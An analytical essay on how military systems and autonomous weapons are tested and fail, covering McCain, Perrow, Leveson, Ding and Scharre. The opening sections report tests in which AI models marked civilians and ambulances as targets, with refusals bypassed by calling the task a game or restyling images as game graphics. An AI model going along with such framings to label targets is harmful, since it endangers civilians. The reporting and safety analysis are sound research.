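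Most models marked targets when asked directly. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to drone images, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79%. Refusals were easy to overcome by telling the model it was playing a game. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that this claim raised the rate for GPT-6 Astra from 6% to 92%, and for GPT-6.1 Sol from 17% to 90%.

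These percentages measure models' willingness to mark something, which may be a legitimate target, so they are not error rates. Vals AI found that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. In one scene, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, according to NDTV. Even a full count of such errors would depend on how many civilians and ambulances the researchers had put in their scenes, so it could not be used to estimate errors on a real battlefield.

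The survey task produced different errors. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, even though 20 of its reports were followed by pictures of the aftermath. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a run in which Opus 5.5 stopped, but after its answers had led to simulated strikes on four adults and two small children.

The closest thing to an error rate comes from the images of the school in Minab. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of its responses, and OpenAI's three models never did. The difference between the models on those images is large and probably real. But all the responses are about one school, so applying the rule of three to the zero for OpenAI's models would not give a valid upper limit on their error rate for schools in general.

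US missiles had hit the same school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The test does not explain that strike. Its models were given images from 2024 and 2025, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the real target database still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. A perfect image classifier could have corrected that data error only if someone had given it a recent picture.

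Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. In both cases, the older version's results would have been very poor predictors of the newer version's behaviour. Restyling the battlefield images to look like game graphics cut Opus 5.5's refusals in one sequence from about 90% to 20%. Test results for one style of picture may therefore not hold for another, even though style has no bearing on whether the request is acceptable.

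The Vals AI tests differed from the use of a fielded weapon. Most of the drone scenes were artificial, and Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in US military workflows. It also did not ask the models to decide on strikes, a request they typically refuse. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the tests assessed image recognition rather than Claude's role in any real operation. The spokesperson also said that the examples were clearly against the company's rules, which is consistent with the first statement.

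According to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, the most capable models will probably need computers outside the drone, and an enemy can jam the link. Smaller models can run on board but are less capable. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals AI sees a more immediate risk in people using large models to label combat video in bulk and training small targeting systems on those labels. A large model that mistakes ambulances for targets could then pass that error to every targeting system trained on its labels.

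The tests also did not include a crew. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, criticises AI companies' own tests because static settings show little about how people use a system under stress and in a chain of command. The same criticism applies here, although including a crew could improve or worsen the outcome, since a crew might catch an error or act on it without question.

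### Operational testing at the Pentagon

Operational testing is meant to close this gap by having ordinary users operate a system in realistic conditions. DOT&E oversees this testing for the US armed forces and had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025.

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without any operational testing, and test versions that differed from the ones troops received. DOT&E also often attached conditions to test plans because the plans covered too little of the operational environment, including arctic weather like that which froze the F-35's landing gear.

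| | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable (reliable, safe and usable) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The numbers for 2025 are too small to establish the decline suggested by the first two rows. With four successes in 11, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 11% to 69%, which includes the earlier 53%. The systems also change from year to year and are not a random sample. The table does support the conclusion that operational tests regularly find serious problems in equipment that developers have already tested.

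DOT&E, the office that oversees this work, has become much smaller since May 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The stated aim was to remove duplication. The annual report mentions "recent T&E workforce reductions" (T&E is test and evaluation) and a plan to study which skills are now missing. It also records that staff shortages kept DOT&E from observing a cyber assessment in August 2025.

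That assessment concerned office software, so it is weak evidence that the cuts have made weapons less safe. The share of adequate tests was also similar to earlier years. But Hegseth gave the order two-thirds of the way through the fiscal year, and many of the evaluations were based on tests done before then. Any effect on weapons would show up mainly in later reports, and a smaller office might notice fewer problems.

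### Accident rates for uncrewed aircraft

Once a system is in service, its accident record can cover far more hours of use than any test programme. The US Air Force counts Class A aircraft mishaps, which are accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost more than a set amount. It reports them as a rate per 100,000 flight hours.

In 2014 the Washington Post published Air Force figures for the service's two main armed drones. The Predator had 13.7 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009 onward. The larger Reaper had 3.17 over the latest five years, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter and 1.47 for the F-15.

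The Predator's mishap rate fell by about two-thirds as the Air Force gained experience. A count of mishaps alone could have hidden this improvement, because about 14 would occur in 100,000 flight hours at the early rate and in 300,000 hours at the later rate.

Experience is probably not the only cause of the fall. In October 2009 the Pentagon raised the cost threshold for a Class A mishap from $1 million to $2 million, which removed some damaged aircraft from the count. A destroyed Predator, worth about $4 million, counted under either threshold, so the change is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

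Mishaps can reasonably be counted per flight hour or per flight, and the choice changes the comparison. Take-off and landing are often the riskiest parts of a flight, and drones fly long missions, so they take off and land less often per hour flown. If a Predator mission lasts 20 hours and an F-16 mission two, the figures above work out at about one mishap per 1,000 Predator flights and one per 25,000 F-16 flights. The Predator's mishap rate is about 2.4 times the F-16's per hour, but about 24 times per flight.

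Mishap rates are very weak evidence about autonomous targeting, because pilots flew both drones by remote control and people chose the targets. The Air Force also does not count losses to enemy fire as mishaps, and its flight mishap rate does not normally include a strike on the wrong people if the aircraft is undamaged. On 29 August 2021, a Reaper strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, whom US forces had mistaken for a threat. A flight like that adds hours without adding a mishap, so it slightly lowers the aircraft's mishap rate.

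A comparable rate for wrong targets would require a count of every target a weapon selected and a reliable check of what each one was. No armed force appears to publish such figures.

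## Theories of why complex military systems fail

Researchers have four main explanations for failures in complex military systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the structure of some technologies makes accidents unavoidable. High-reliability researchers studied organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents and attributed their safety to the way their people work. The engineer Nancy Leveson looks for missing controls at every level, from government offices down to circuits. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks at how armed forces buy software.

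A collision at sea in 2017 is a useful case for comparing them, because each can explain part of it.

### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

The McCain had a new control system, built by Northrop Grumman, in which touch screens replaced the propellers' mechanical throttles. The Navy wanted it partly because it let as few as three sailors run the bridge. According to ProPublica's investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues, the system issued alerts 63 times that August, mostly about steering. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting its automated functions and often used a backup manual mode that gave him more direct control.

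Sanchez ordered backup mode at about 4:35 a.m., after yet another false alarm. Normally, sailors at both consoles have to press a button before steering passes from one to the other. Backup mode removes this safeguard, so another station can take the steering by itself.

About 45 minutes later, Sanchez saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to control steering and speed together. He told Bordeaux to keep the wheel and told a second sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to take the throttles at the next console. Someone transferred the steering to Mitchell's console by mistake. The only sign was a small line of green text on each screen, and neither man noticed it. Bordeaux turned the wheel, nothing happened, and at 5:20:39 he called out that he had lost steering.

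The steering still worked, but it was controlled from the wrong console. The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, and nobody was applying any, so it began to turn left. Meanwhile, the sailors were transferring control of the throttles to Mitchell's console one at a time, which unlinked the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell slowed the left propeller without realising that the right one was still running fast, so the ship turned left more sharply.

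The officers ordered sailors in the stern to take over. The bridge and the stern each had a large red button that brought control to its own station, but many of the crew believed it sent control to the stern. A sailor in the stern pressed his button, and another on the bridge then pressed the one there and took control back. The stern regained the steering half a minute before the ships collided, three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call.

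The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found no malfunction in the steering. Its report *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy. The board also concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

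Nobody has established who transferred the steering. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor denied doing it. Investigators ruled out a malfunction because the system's logs did not show one. Software can fail without logging the failure, but a wrong button press is the simpler explanation.

Sanchez admitted dereliction of duty in court after the Navy withdrew a homicide charge against him. The chief petty officer in charge of training made the same plea, although he had received at most an hour of instruction himself. Studying the Navy's manual would have given them only limited help. According to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, the manual did not fully explain how to split steering and throttles in backup mode, and it never mentioned the on-screen box that linked the propellers.

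### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They misjudged how much water was left and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

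In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part immediately affects others because, in the definition UNIDIR uses, there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but a mistake in one department rarely harms another within minutes. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

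Complexity allows small faults to combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves too little time to work out what is happening. Operators of a complex system also need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but those of a tightly coupled one need to follow central instructions at once. Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both, so some accidents were unavoidable. He called them "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, however rare they are.

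Perrow's theory does not cover every accident. He called an accident a component failure accident if one part fails and disables others along a path the designers could foresee.

The false warning at NORAD in 1979 fits his theory quite well. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites a declassified military history that describes two coincidences. The test data entered the warning system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the test messages happened to continue the numbering of the last real ones. Nobody could reasonably have predicted this combination, but it was easy to foresee that using the live system for tests might cause some kind of trouble.

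The Patriot failure at Dhahran does not fit theories of complex-system failure well. It came from one arithmetic error that engineers had already written a fix for, and the crew had days to restart the computer.

The McCain collision falls somewhere in between. Several small mistakes combined within three minutes, and the officers could not understand why the ship was turning with its rudders at zero. But Ding points out that many of the weaknesses were predictable, since the touch-screen throttles conflicted with the Defense Department's design standards.

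### Sagan and safeguards that cause failures

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's ideas to US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent accidents, so they were a hard test for a pessimistic theory. Sagan still found a long series of near misses. He also found that people often hid or played down mistakes to protect themselves or their units, which made it harder for the organisation to learn from them.

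Some of the near misses began with a safety device. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for pilots to take off instead of the sabotage alarm, and crews started towards the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out and stopped them.

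A simple calculation shows why extra safeguards can do harm. Suppose that each of n independent sensors misses a real attack with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability q. If any one sensor can trigger the alarm, then

probability of missing an attack = mⁿ

probability of a false alarm = 1 - (1 - q)ⁿ

If each sensor independently has a 10% chance of missing an attack and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and any one sensor can trigger the alarm, going from one sensor to three cuts the chance of missing an attack from 10% to 0.1% but raises the chance of a false alarm from 1% to about 3%. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks. Extra sensors also need extra wiring and procedures, which can fail in ways this calculation leaves out.

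Safeguards can themselves cause failures. In the McCain's backup mode, one station could take the steering from another without permission, because an attack might destroy the bridge and sailors elsewhere would then have to act at once. This also let someone take the steering by accident in peacetime. NORAD's false alarms in 1980 also came from a safeguard, the messages that checked whether its lines were working.

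Safeguards can also work as intended. Direct feeds from the sensors helped officers identify NORAD's false warnings. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to examine what each safeguard might do when it fails, not to have fewer safeguards.

### What evidence would count against Perrow

Neither a single accident nor a long period without one can refute the claim that some accidents are unavoidable. By the rule of three, 30 years without a catastrophe is still consistent with an average of one every ten years. If people call a system complex only after it has failed, no evidence could count against the theory.

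A fairer test would rate systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then compare their accident rates. If complex, tightly coupled systems had no more accidents than simpler ones with similar hazards and exposure, that would be evidence against Perrow's theory. Frederick Wolf compared US oil refineries in 2001 and found more accidental chemical releases at the more complex ones, which supports the theory. No comparable study of weapons seems to exist.

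A complex system can also become much safer without becoming simpler, and airliners are a strong example. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968-1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018-2022. Airliners became more computerised over this period. This is consistent with Perrow's claim that some accidents will happen, but the claim matters much less if people can make them 39 times rarer.

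Critics also question Perrow's original case, the accident at Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist, pointed out that the same kind of valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, where operators made a similar mistake without serious damage. Engineers had warned about the problem, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The accident was therefore less surprising than Perrow thought, and it resembles Dhahran, where the warning that arrived was vague and gave no time limit.

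### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, including US aircraft carriers, that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. Serious accidents on the carriers were rare, even though jets land on a short, moving runway surrounded by fuel, weapons and other aircraft, and many of the crew are young and soon move to other jobs.

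The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and an unusual use of authority. Rank governs routine work, but when the pace rises, whoever knows the problem best makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck is unsafe. This directly answers Perrow, because the same organisation can be strict at one moment and flexible the next.

Crews also report their own mistakes. Karl Weick, another researcher in this tradition, described a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers sent the airborne jets to bases on land until someone found it, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

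Submarines provide stronger evidence because their record is much longer. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the Thresher, with 129 people aboard. It then began SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof for the parts that keep water out and let the boat surface. The only submarine it has lost since is the Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Losses fell too far for chance to be a likely explanation, though better engineering probably explains some of the decline.

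These researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could easily mistake a common habit for a cause of safety. They also mostly studied peacetime operations. A carrier can send its jets elsewhere while sailors look for a missing tool, but a Patriot crew cannot delay its response to an incoming missile. During its 2024-2025 Red Sea deployment, the carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship and lost two fighters in accidents, in addition to the one the Gettysburg shot down.

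### Aegis and Patriot

The Navy and the Army use similar machines, Aegis and Patriot, which makes it possible to compare the two organisations. Kahn and colleagues show that both systems can identify tracks automatically, propose targets for a person to approve, or fire by themselves while a person supervises.

The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode in 2002 guidance and trained its crews to trust it. The Navy assigns several trained sailors to identify each Aegis track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might not be working properly.

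The comparison shows that two organisations can give people very different roles around similar automation, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. Aegis crews shot down an airliner from the Vincennes and a friendly jet from the Gettysburg. The 1991 manual also told sailors that if time was short and the correct reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew could follow this advice and shoot down a friend whose equipment had failed. There is no published rate of wrong shots per friendly aircraft for either system.

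A good deal of evidence supports the high-reliability explanation of the McCain collision. The crew were badly trained and very tired. Sanchez had rejected advice from his navigator and his second in command to put more people on watch, because he wanted the crew to get another hour of sleep. Ralph Soule, who has analysed the collision using high-reliability theory, notes that the qualification standard did not require sailors to show they could transfer the controls. Investigators in Singapore found that several people on watch had come from a ship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

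But Sanchez was also an experienced officer who had consulted two other captains and decided to bypass automation he distrusted. High-reliability researchers generally praise this kind of judgement, but here it removed the safeguard. Discretion is only useful if people understand the equipment well enough to know what protection they lose by bypassing it.

### Leveson's systems approach

Leveson, of MIT, argues that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification. A system made entirely of reliable parts can still cause an accident, as the hypothetical pier gun did.

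One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing. The software, which was programmed to shut down the engines after a landing, then did so about 40 metres above the ground. The F-35 in Alaska crashed after a similar confusion between air and ground.

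In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person, a computer or a government office, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. Each controller relies on a model of the process, meaning its current picture of what is going on. Control is unsafe if the controller

- fails to act when it should
- acts when it should not
- acts too early, too late or in the wrong order
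- stops too soon or carries on too long.

Bordeaux wrongly thought he still had the steering, and the line of green text was poor feedback. The Navy's senior managers had a similar problem. Miller and colleagues report that the Navy's database for tracking faults in major ship systems did not mention the new controls until 2018, the year after the collision. Sailors had been restarting the system and disabling its touch screens, but the database never recorded these workarounds.

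Leveson also analysed the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq. The fighter pilots and helicopter crews had different orders with different identification codes, so a helicopter crew using the code in its own orders could not answer the fighters' first check correctly. The rules required fighters to sweep the area before anyone else entered, but over time the helicopters had become an exception. Each unit had adjusted its work in ways that made sense locally, and nobody was making sure that the rules were still consistent with each other.

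This approach explains more of the cases than the others, partly because it is so broad. After any accident, an analyst can find some control that would have prevented it. A better test is whether analysts can use the method to find dangers before an accident. Leveson reports that when analysts applied it to US missile defences, they found so many ways to launch an interceptor by mistake that the programme spent six months fixing them. This is encouraging, but she developed the method herself, and in a fair trial a second team would analyse the same system using another method.

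### Ding on how armed forces buy software

Ding agrees that an accident can happen without broken code, but thinks researchers start their analysis too late. They study how a crew used a system, although contractors and procurement officials made many important decisions years earlier. He criticizes the "waterfall" method, in which developers write down the requirements, then design, build and test the software in that order. Users try it properly only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

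He describes three results: users get confusing displays, developers miss dangers because they don't know how people will use the system, and problems found in testing may remain because fixing them would cost too much.

To test this, Ding traced events backwards in four cases, using declassified documents, archived discussions from an online forum on computer risks, and interviews with engineers and officers. He looked for evidence that his explanation predicts and the others do not, such as a known weakness that had little to do with complexity and that training could not have fixed. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate Perrow's theory or high-reliability research.

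Matt Jaffe, an engineer and Vietnam veteran, worked in the mid-1970s on Aegis, the combat system the USS Vincennes was using in 1988. He told Ding that he had pushed for the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up screaming at his boss. The Navy reviewed the written requirements and then held one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe admits that his managers had some valid objections, since space on the display was limited and the radar might not have measured changes in altitude accurately.

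By 2003, operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in the crews' training. Patriot's identification equipment was also well known to be weak. Ding concedes that the false tracks suspected in that year's F/A-18 shootdown are closer to Perrow's idea of an unexpected interaction.

The Navy updated the USS McCain's controls without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. It surveyed crews about the controls only after the ship's 2017 collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles. In August 2019 the Navy planned to fit these on every destroyer with the touch-screen system, starting the following summer (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). Ding writes that there is no evidence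 of users' input in the redesign. This seems too strong, because the Navy brought back the throttles after sailors asked for them. But the change was slow. In May 2023 sailors from the destroyer Fitzgerald were still training on the new controls in a laboratory because their ship did not have them yet (Sullivan, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, 2023).

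### The Kabul airlift, 2021

Ding's fourth case, the Kabul airlift, is a success. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with software from Kessel Run, its own software organisation. Kessel Run's developers release small changes, watch how people use them and revise. They had replaced an earlier programme, awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, that after ten years had still involved users very little.

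The military planned and directed 2,627 flights. This was far more than the software could comfortably handle, and it began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours the team had added computing capacity and changed the display to fit more missions on the screen. They tried the changes on a separate copy first, while liaison officers asked users what they needed.

The software failed for a time, and involving users earlier had not prepared it for an evacuation of this size. The case supports the narrower claim that developers who work closely with users can repair a problem quickly.

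Even this evidence is limited. The accounts come mostly from the Air Force and people who worked at Kessel Run. Ding refers to a single planning tool, but the articles he cites describe two, C2IMERA and SlapShot. The general he quotes was praising C2IMERA, while the engineer's account of testing changes on a copy comes from an article about SlapShot. Even if the software caused no accidents in the 2,627 flights, the accident rate could still be as high as about one in 900 flights, using the rule of three for a 95% confidence limit.

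### Whether Ding's cases separate the theories

Ding's four cases leave half of the comparison empty.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Users involved late | Vincennes, Patriot, McCain | Not studied |
| Users involved early | Not studied | Kabul |

US armed forces used the waterfall method for most of their software, including software that never contributed to an accident. If, hypothetically, 95% of systems were built this way and the method had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would all involve waterfall systems 86% of the time (0.95³). The fact that several accidents involved waterfall systems is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the method caused them.

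Ding's argument therefore rests mostly on historical evidence, much of which fits more than one theory. Jaffe had fought in the kind of setting where sailors would use Aegis, and he told his managers what those sailors needed, but the managers overruled him. High-reliability researchers would also recognise this as a failure to defer to expertise, although it happened at a contractor instead of on a ship. Jaffe was also recalling the argument almost 50 years later, when he knew about the airliner.

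The McCain case supports Ding's view that the design mattered, but better training might have been enough to prevent the collision. The NTSB found that the crew would probably have avoided it if they had pressed the red button on the bridge as soon as they thought they had lost steering. Northrop Grumman had also kept improving the system, so the controls differed from ship to ship. This complicates Ding's remedy, because frequent improvements give sailors more versions to learn.

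Kabul is the weakest case for distinguishing between the theories. Scheduling software is less tightly coupled than a missile battery, since planners can often delay a flight while they fix a problem. Perrow would therefore expect it to cause fewer disasters regardless of how the developers worked. The liaison officers and quick repairs also resemble what high-reliability researchers recommend.

Ding shows that procurement can cause the problems the other theories describe, by producing a system that is too complex or that crews cannot learn properly. Official inquiries easily miss this. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

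As the Navy adds mechanical throttles to its destroyers one ship at a time, it could count mistaken transfers of control per 1,000 hours on ships with and without them. This would show whether the new design is safer, but not whether a different way of buying software would have produced it sooner.

### Was the F-22 failure a normal accident?

If the leaked message is right, the F-22s failed at the date line because of one software fault, which a single test at 180° longitude could have exposed. In Perrow's terms, this is probably closer to a component failure than to a surprising combination of small failures.

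The incident gives his theory some support. A pilot could hardly have predicted from the first symptom how many other systems would degrade, and the restarts might have failed because of an interaction nobody had considered. But the situation around the jets was loosely coupled, because the pilots had enough time and fuel to call the manufacturer and follow the tankers home.

High-reliability researchers would probably approve of the flight lead's decision to turn back and recall the two jets behind him. Leveson would ask why nobody had required a safe crossing of 180° longitude or, if someone had, why nobody had checked it. Ding's explanation is possible, but no public document shows whether pilots asked for such a test or what the developers replied. Involving pilots earlier might not have helped, since none had yet flown the aircraft across the Pacific.

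### What each theory recommends

Perrow's advice is the most radical. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their potential accidents were too terrible to accept, but he was willing to keep and improve air travel and chemical plants. The others assume that armed forces will keep dangerous systems and try to make them safer. The last column of the table below suggests how each idea might have applied to Patriot in 2003.

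| Theory | Recommendation | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Abandon the most dangerous systems; simplify others and add slack | No automatic fire where friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles |
| High reliability | Train on hard cases, reward people who report mistakes, let experts decide | Crews who know when to doubt the computer |
| Leveson | Identify unsafe actions before design, then add controls and feedback at every level | No launch at aircraft until the battery has checked other radars' tracks |
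| Ding | Involve users from the first design and keep revising the software | Crews help to set criteria that fit Iraq's actual missiles |

These measures can work together, but they can also conflict. Leveson's extra checks add the complexity that Perrow wanted to remove, and a Patriot that waits for confirmation from another radar may miss a real missile. The frequent revisions Ding recommends make earlier test results less informative. He accepts that they may be wrong for nuclear command and control, where developers may need to settle the requirements in advance.

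The choice was difficult even on the McCain. The Navy told its captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, the same arrangement Sanchez had ordered minutes before the collision. The NTSB advised them to keep the computer-assisted mode on except in an emergency, which meant relying on automation that Sanchez had good reason to distrust.

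## From past failures to trust in autonomous weapons

Perrow and the researchers who answered him wrote about dangerous technology in general. In 2016 Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, applied Perrow's ideas to autonomous weapons. He left law and ethics aside, assumed that such a weapon would work properly under most conditions, and asked how much riskier it would be than a similar weapon for which a person approves each target.

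### Scharre's argument

Scharre starts from the premise that testing does not find every fault in complex software. He cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35 has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones were not.

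He adds that identical weapons share the same faults, as the F-22s' navigation units did, so they can fail at the same time. One person's mistake can kill many others, but people vary more than identical weapons do, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

An enemy will also look for faults to exploit. Everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon's opponents may hack it, send it false signals, or learn how it behaves and take advantage of that.

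Finally, a weapon that nobody can stop may go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. For Scharre, a human supervisor is useful because they can notice the first mistake and prevent the next ones, even if they don't prevent the first.

He concludes that an autonomous weapon could fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because each failure could do much more damage. A failure might kill large numbers of friendly troops or turn a crisis into a war. He recommends that armed forces keep a person in control wherever communications allow and accept fully autonomous weapons only if the military need is very high. He also recommends that they agree on international rules for these weapons, but he does not call for a ban.

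Scharre uses the F-22s to illustrate how software can interact with its surroundings in ways that testers miss. He relies on Shepperd's exaggerated account of a total computer failure, but the exaggeration does not affect his point, since the testers missed the problem even though the date line is on every map.

The incident supports his premises about hidden faults and identical copies, but not those about enemies and unstoppable attacks. If anything, the pilots' safe return is an argument for having people who can take over when a system fails.

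### How many wrong attacks one failure can cause

To show why control matters, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that all four could use the same sensor and targeting software. Two of them already exist: the HARM missile and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones.

| Weapon | What the person decides | Time in the air | Possible wrong attacks before a person can step in |
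|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Which radar to attack | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | Which area to search | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | Whether to attack each radar it finds | Many hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | Which area to search | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Like the HARM, the Harpy can make at most one wrong attack, but it has over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. Its operator can also judge only the area as a whole, whereas someone who fires a HARM at a particular radar can consider whether that radar stands next to a school.

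The reusable drone adds another danger because a commander might send it on armed patrol during a crisis without intending to attack anyone, whereas launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force. If the drone then attacked a radar, its software rather than the commander would in effect have started the fighting.

A simple formula brings these factors together:

wrong attacks per failure = rate of fire × time until someone intervenes × number of weapons affected

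The weapon's ammunition sets an upper limit. In the invented example below, each drone carries eight missiles and fires one every two minutes.

| Situation | Drones affected | Time until someone intervenes | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot and stops after the first mistake | 1 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| A supervisor takes a while to notice | 1 | 10 minutes | 5 |
| The same delay, with a fault that all the drones share | 20 | 10 minutes | 100 |
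| Nobody can intervene | 20 | Until the missiles run out | 160 |

These numbers are upper limits, because the drones would also need to find that many wrong targets. At the rate the Gettysburg's crew fired, they could have launched about ten missiles in the nearly five minutes before any order to stop, but they launched only two.

Scharre thinks human control limited the damage from Patriot in 2003. After the first shootdown, the batteries stayed in a standby mode to prevent automatic firing. He argues that if nobody had been able to stop the Patriots, they might have shot down many more aircraft, since the batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. This is plausible but impossible to check. The conditions that led to the shootdowns may have been rare, and the standby mode did not save the F/A-18 pilot ten days later.

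### Faults that engineers find and fix

One objection to Scharre is that software improves. Engineers wrote a fix for the F-22s in about two days. Scharre himself notes that the Army corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns, and that NASA's programmers reduced the number of errors in the space shuttle's code to zero.

But the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, and Scharre thinks the same painstaking method would be unworkable for software many times larger. A fix also often comes too late, as it did at Dhahran.

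Organisations can also be wrong about how safe they have become. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate and more than 1,000 times the managers' estimate.

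The objection is still good for weapons that armed forces have used for years in similar conditions. It is weakest for a new weapon fielded in large numbers at once, because every unit may contain a fault nobody has had time to find.

### Human error and enemy deception

People also misidentify targets, so an autonomous weapon does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, studied American operations in Afghanistan and found that misidentification was one of the main reasons US forces killed civilians. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he argued for human control throughout an operation, from planning to the final shot, rather than reliance on one person at the moment of firing.

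CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) suggests using AI to warn people about civilians or protected symbols they have missed. This is a strong case for using AI as a second check on human judgement, but a weaker one for removing the person, because a system that is good at spotting a hospital's red cross may still be bad at choosing targets.

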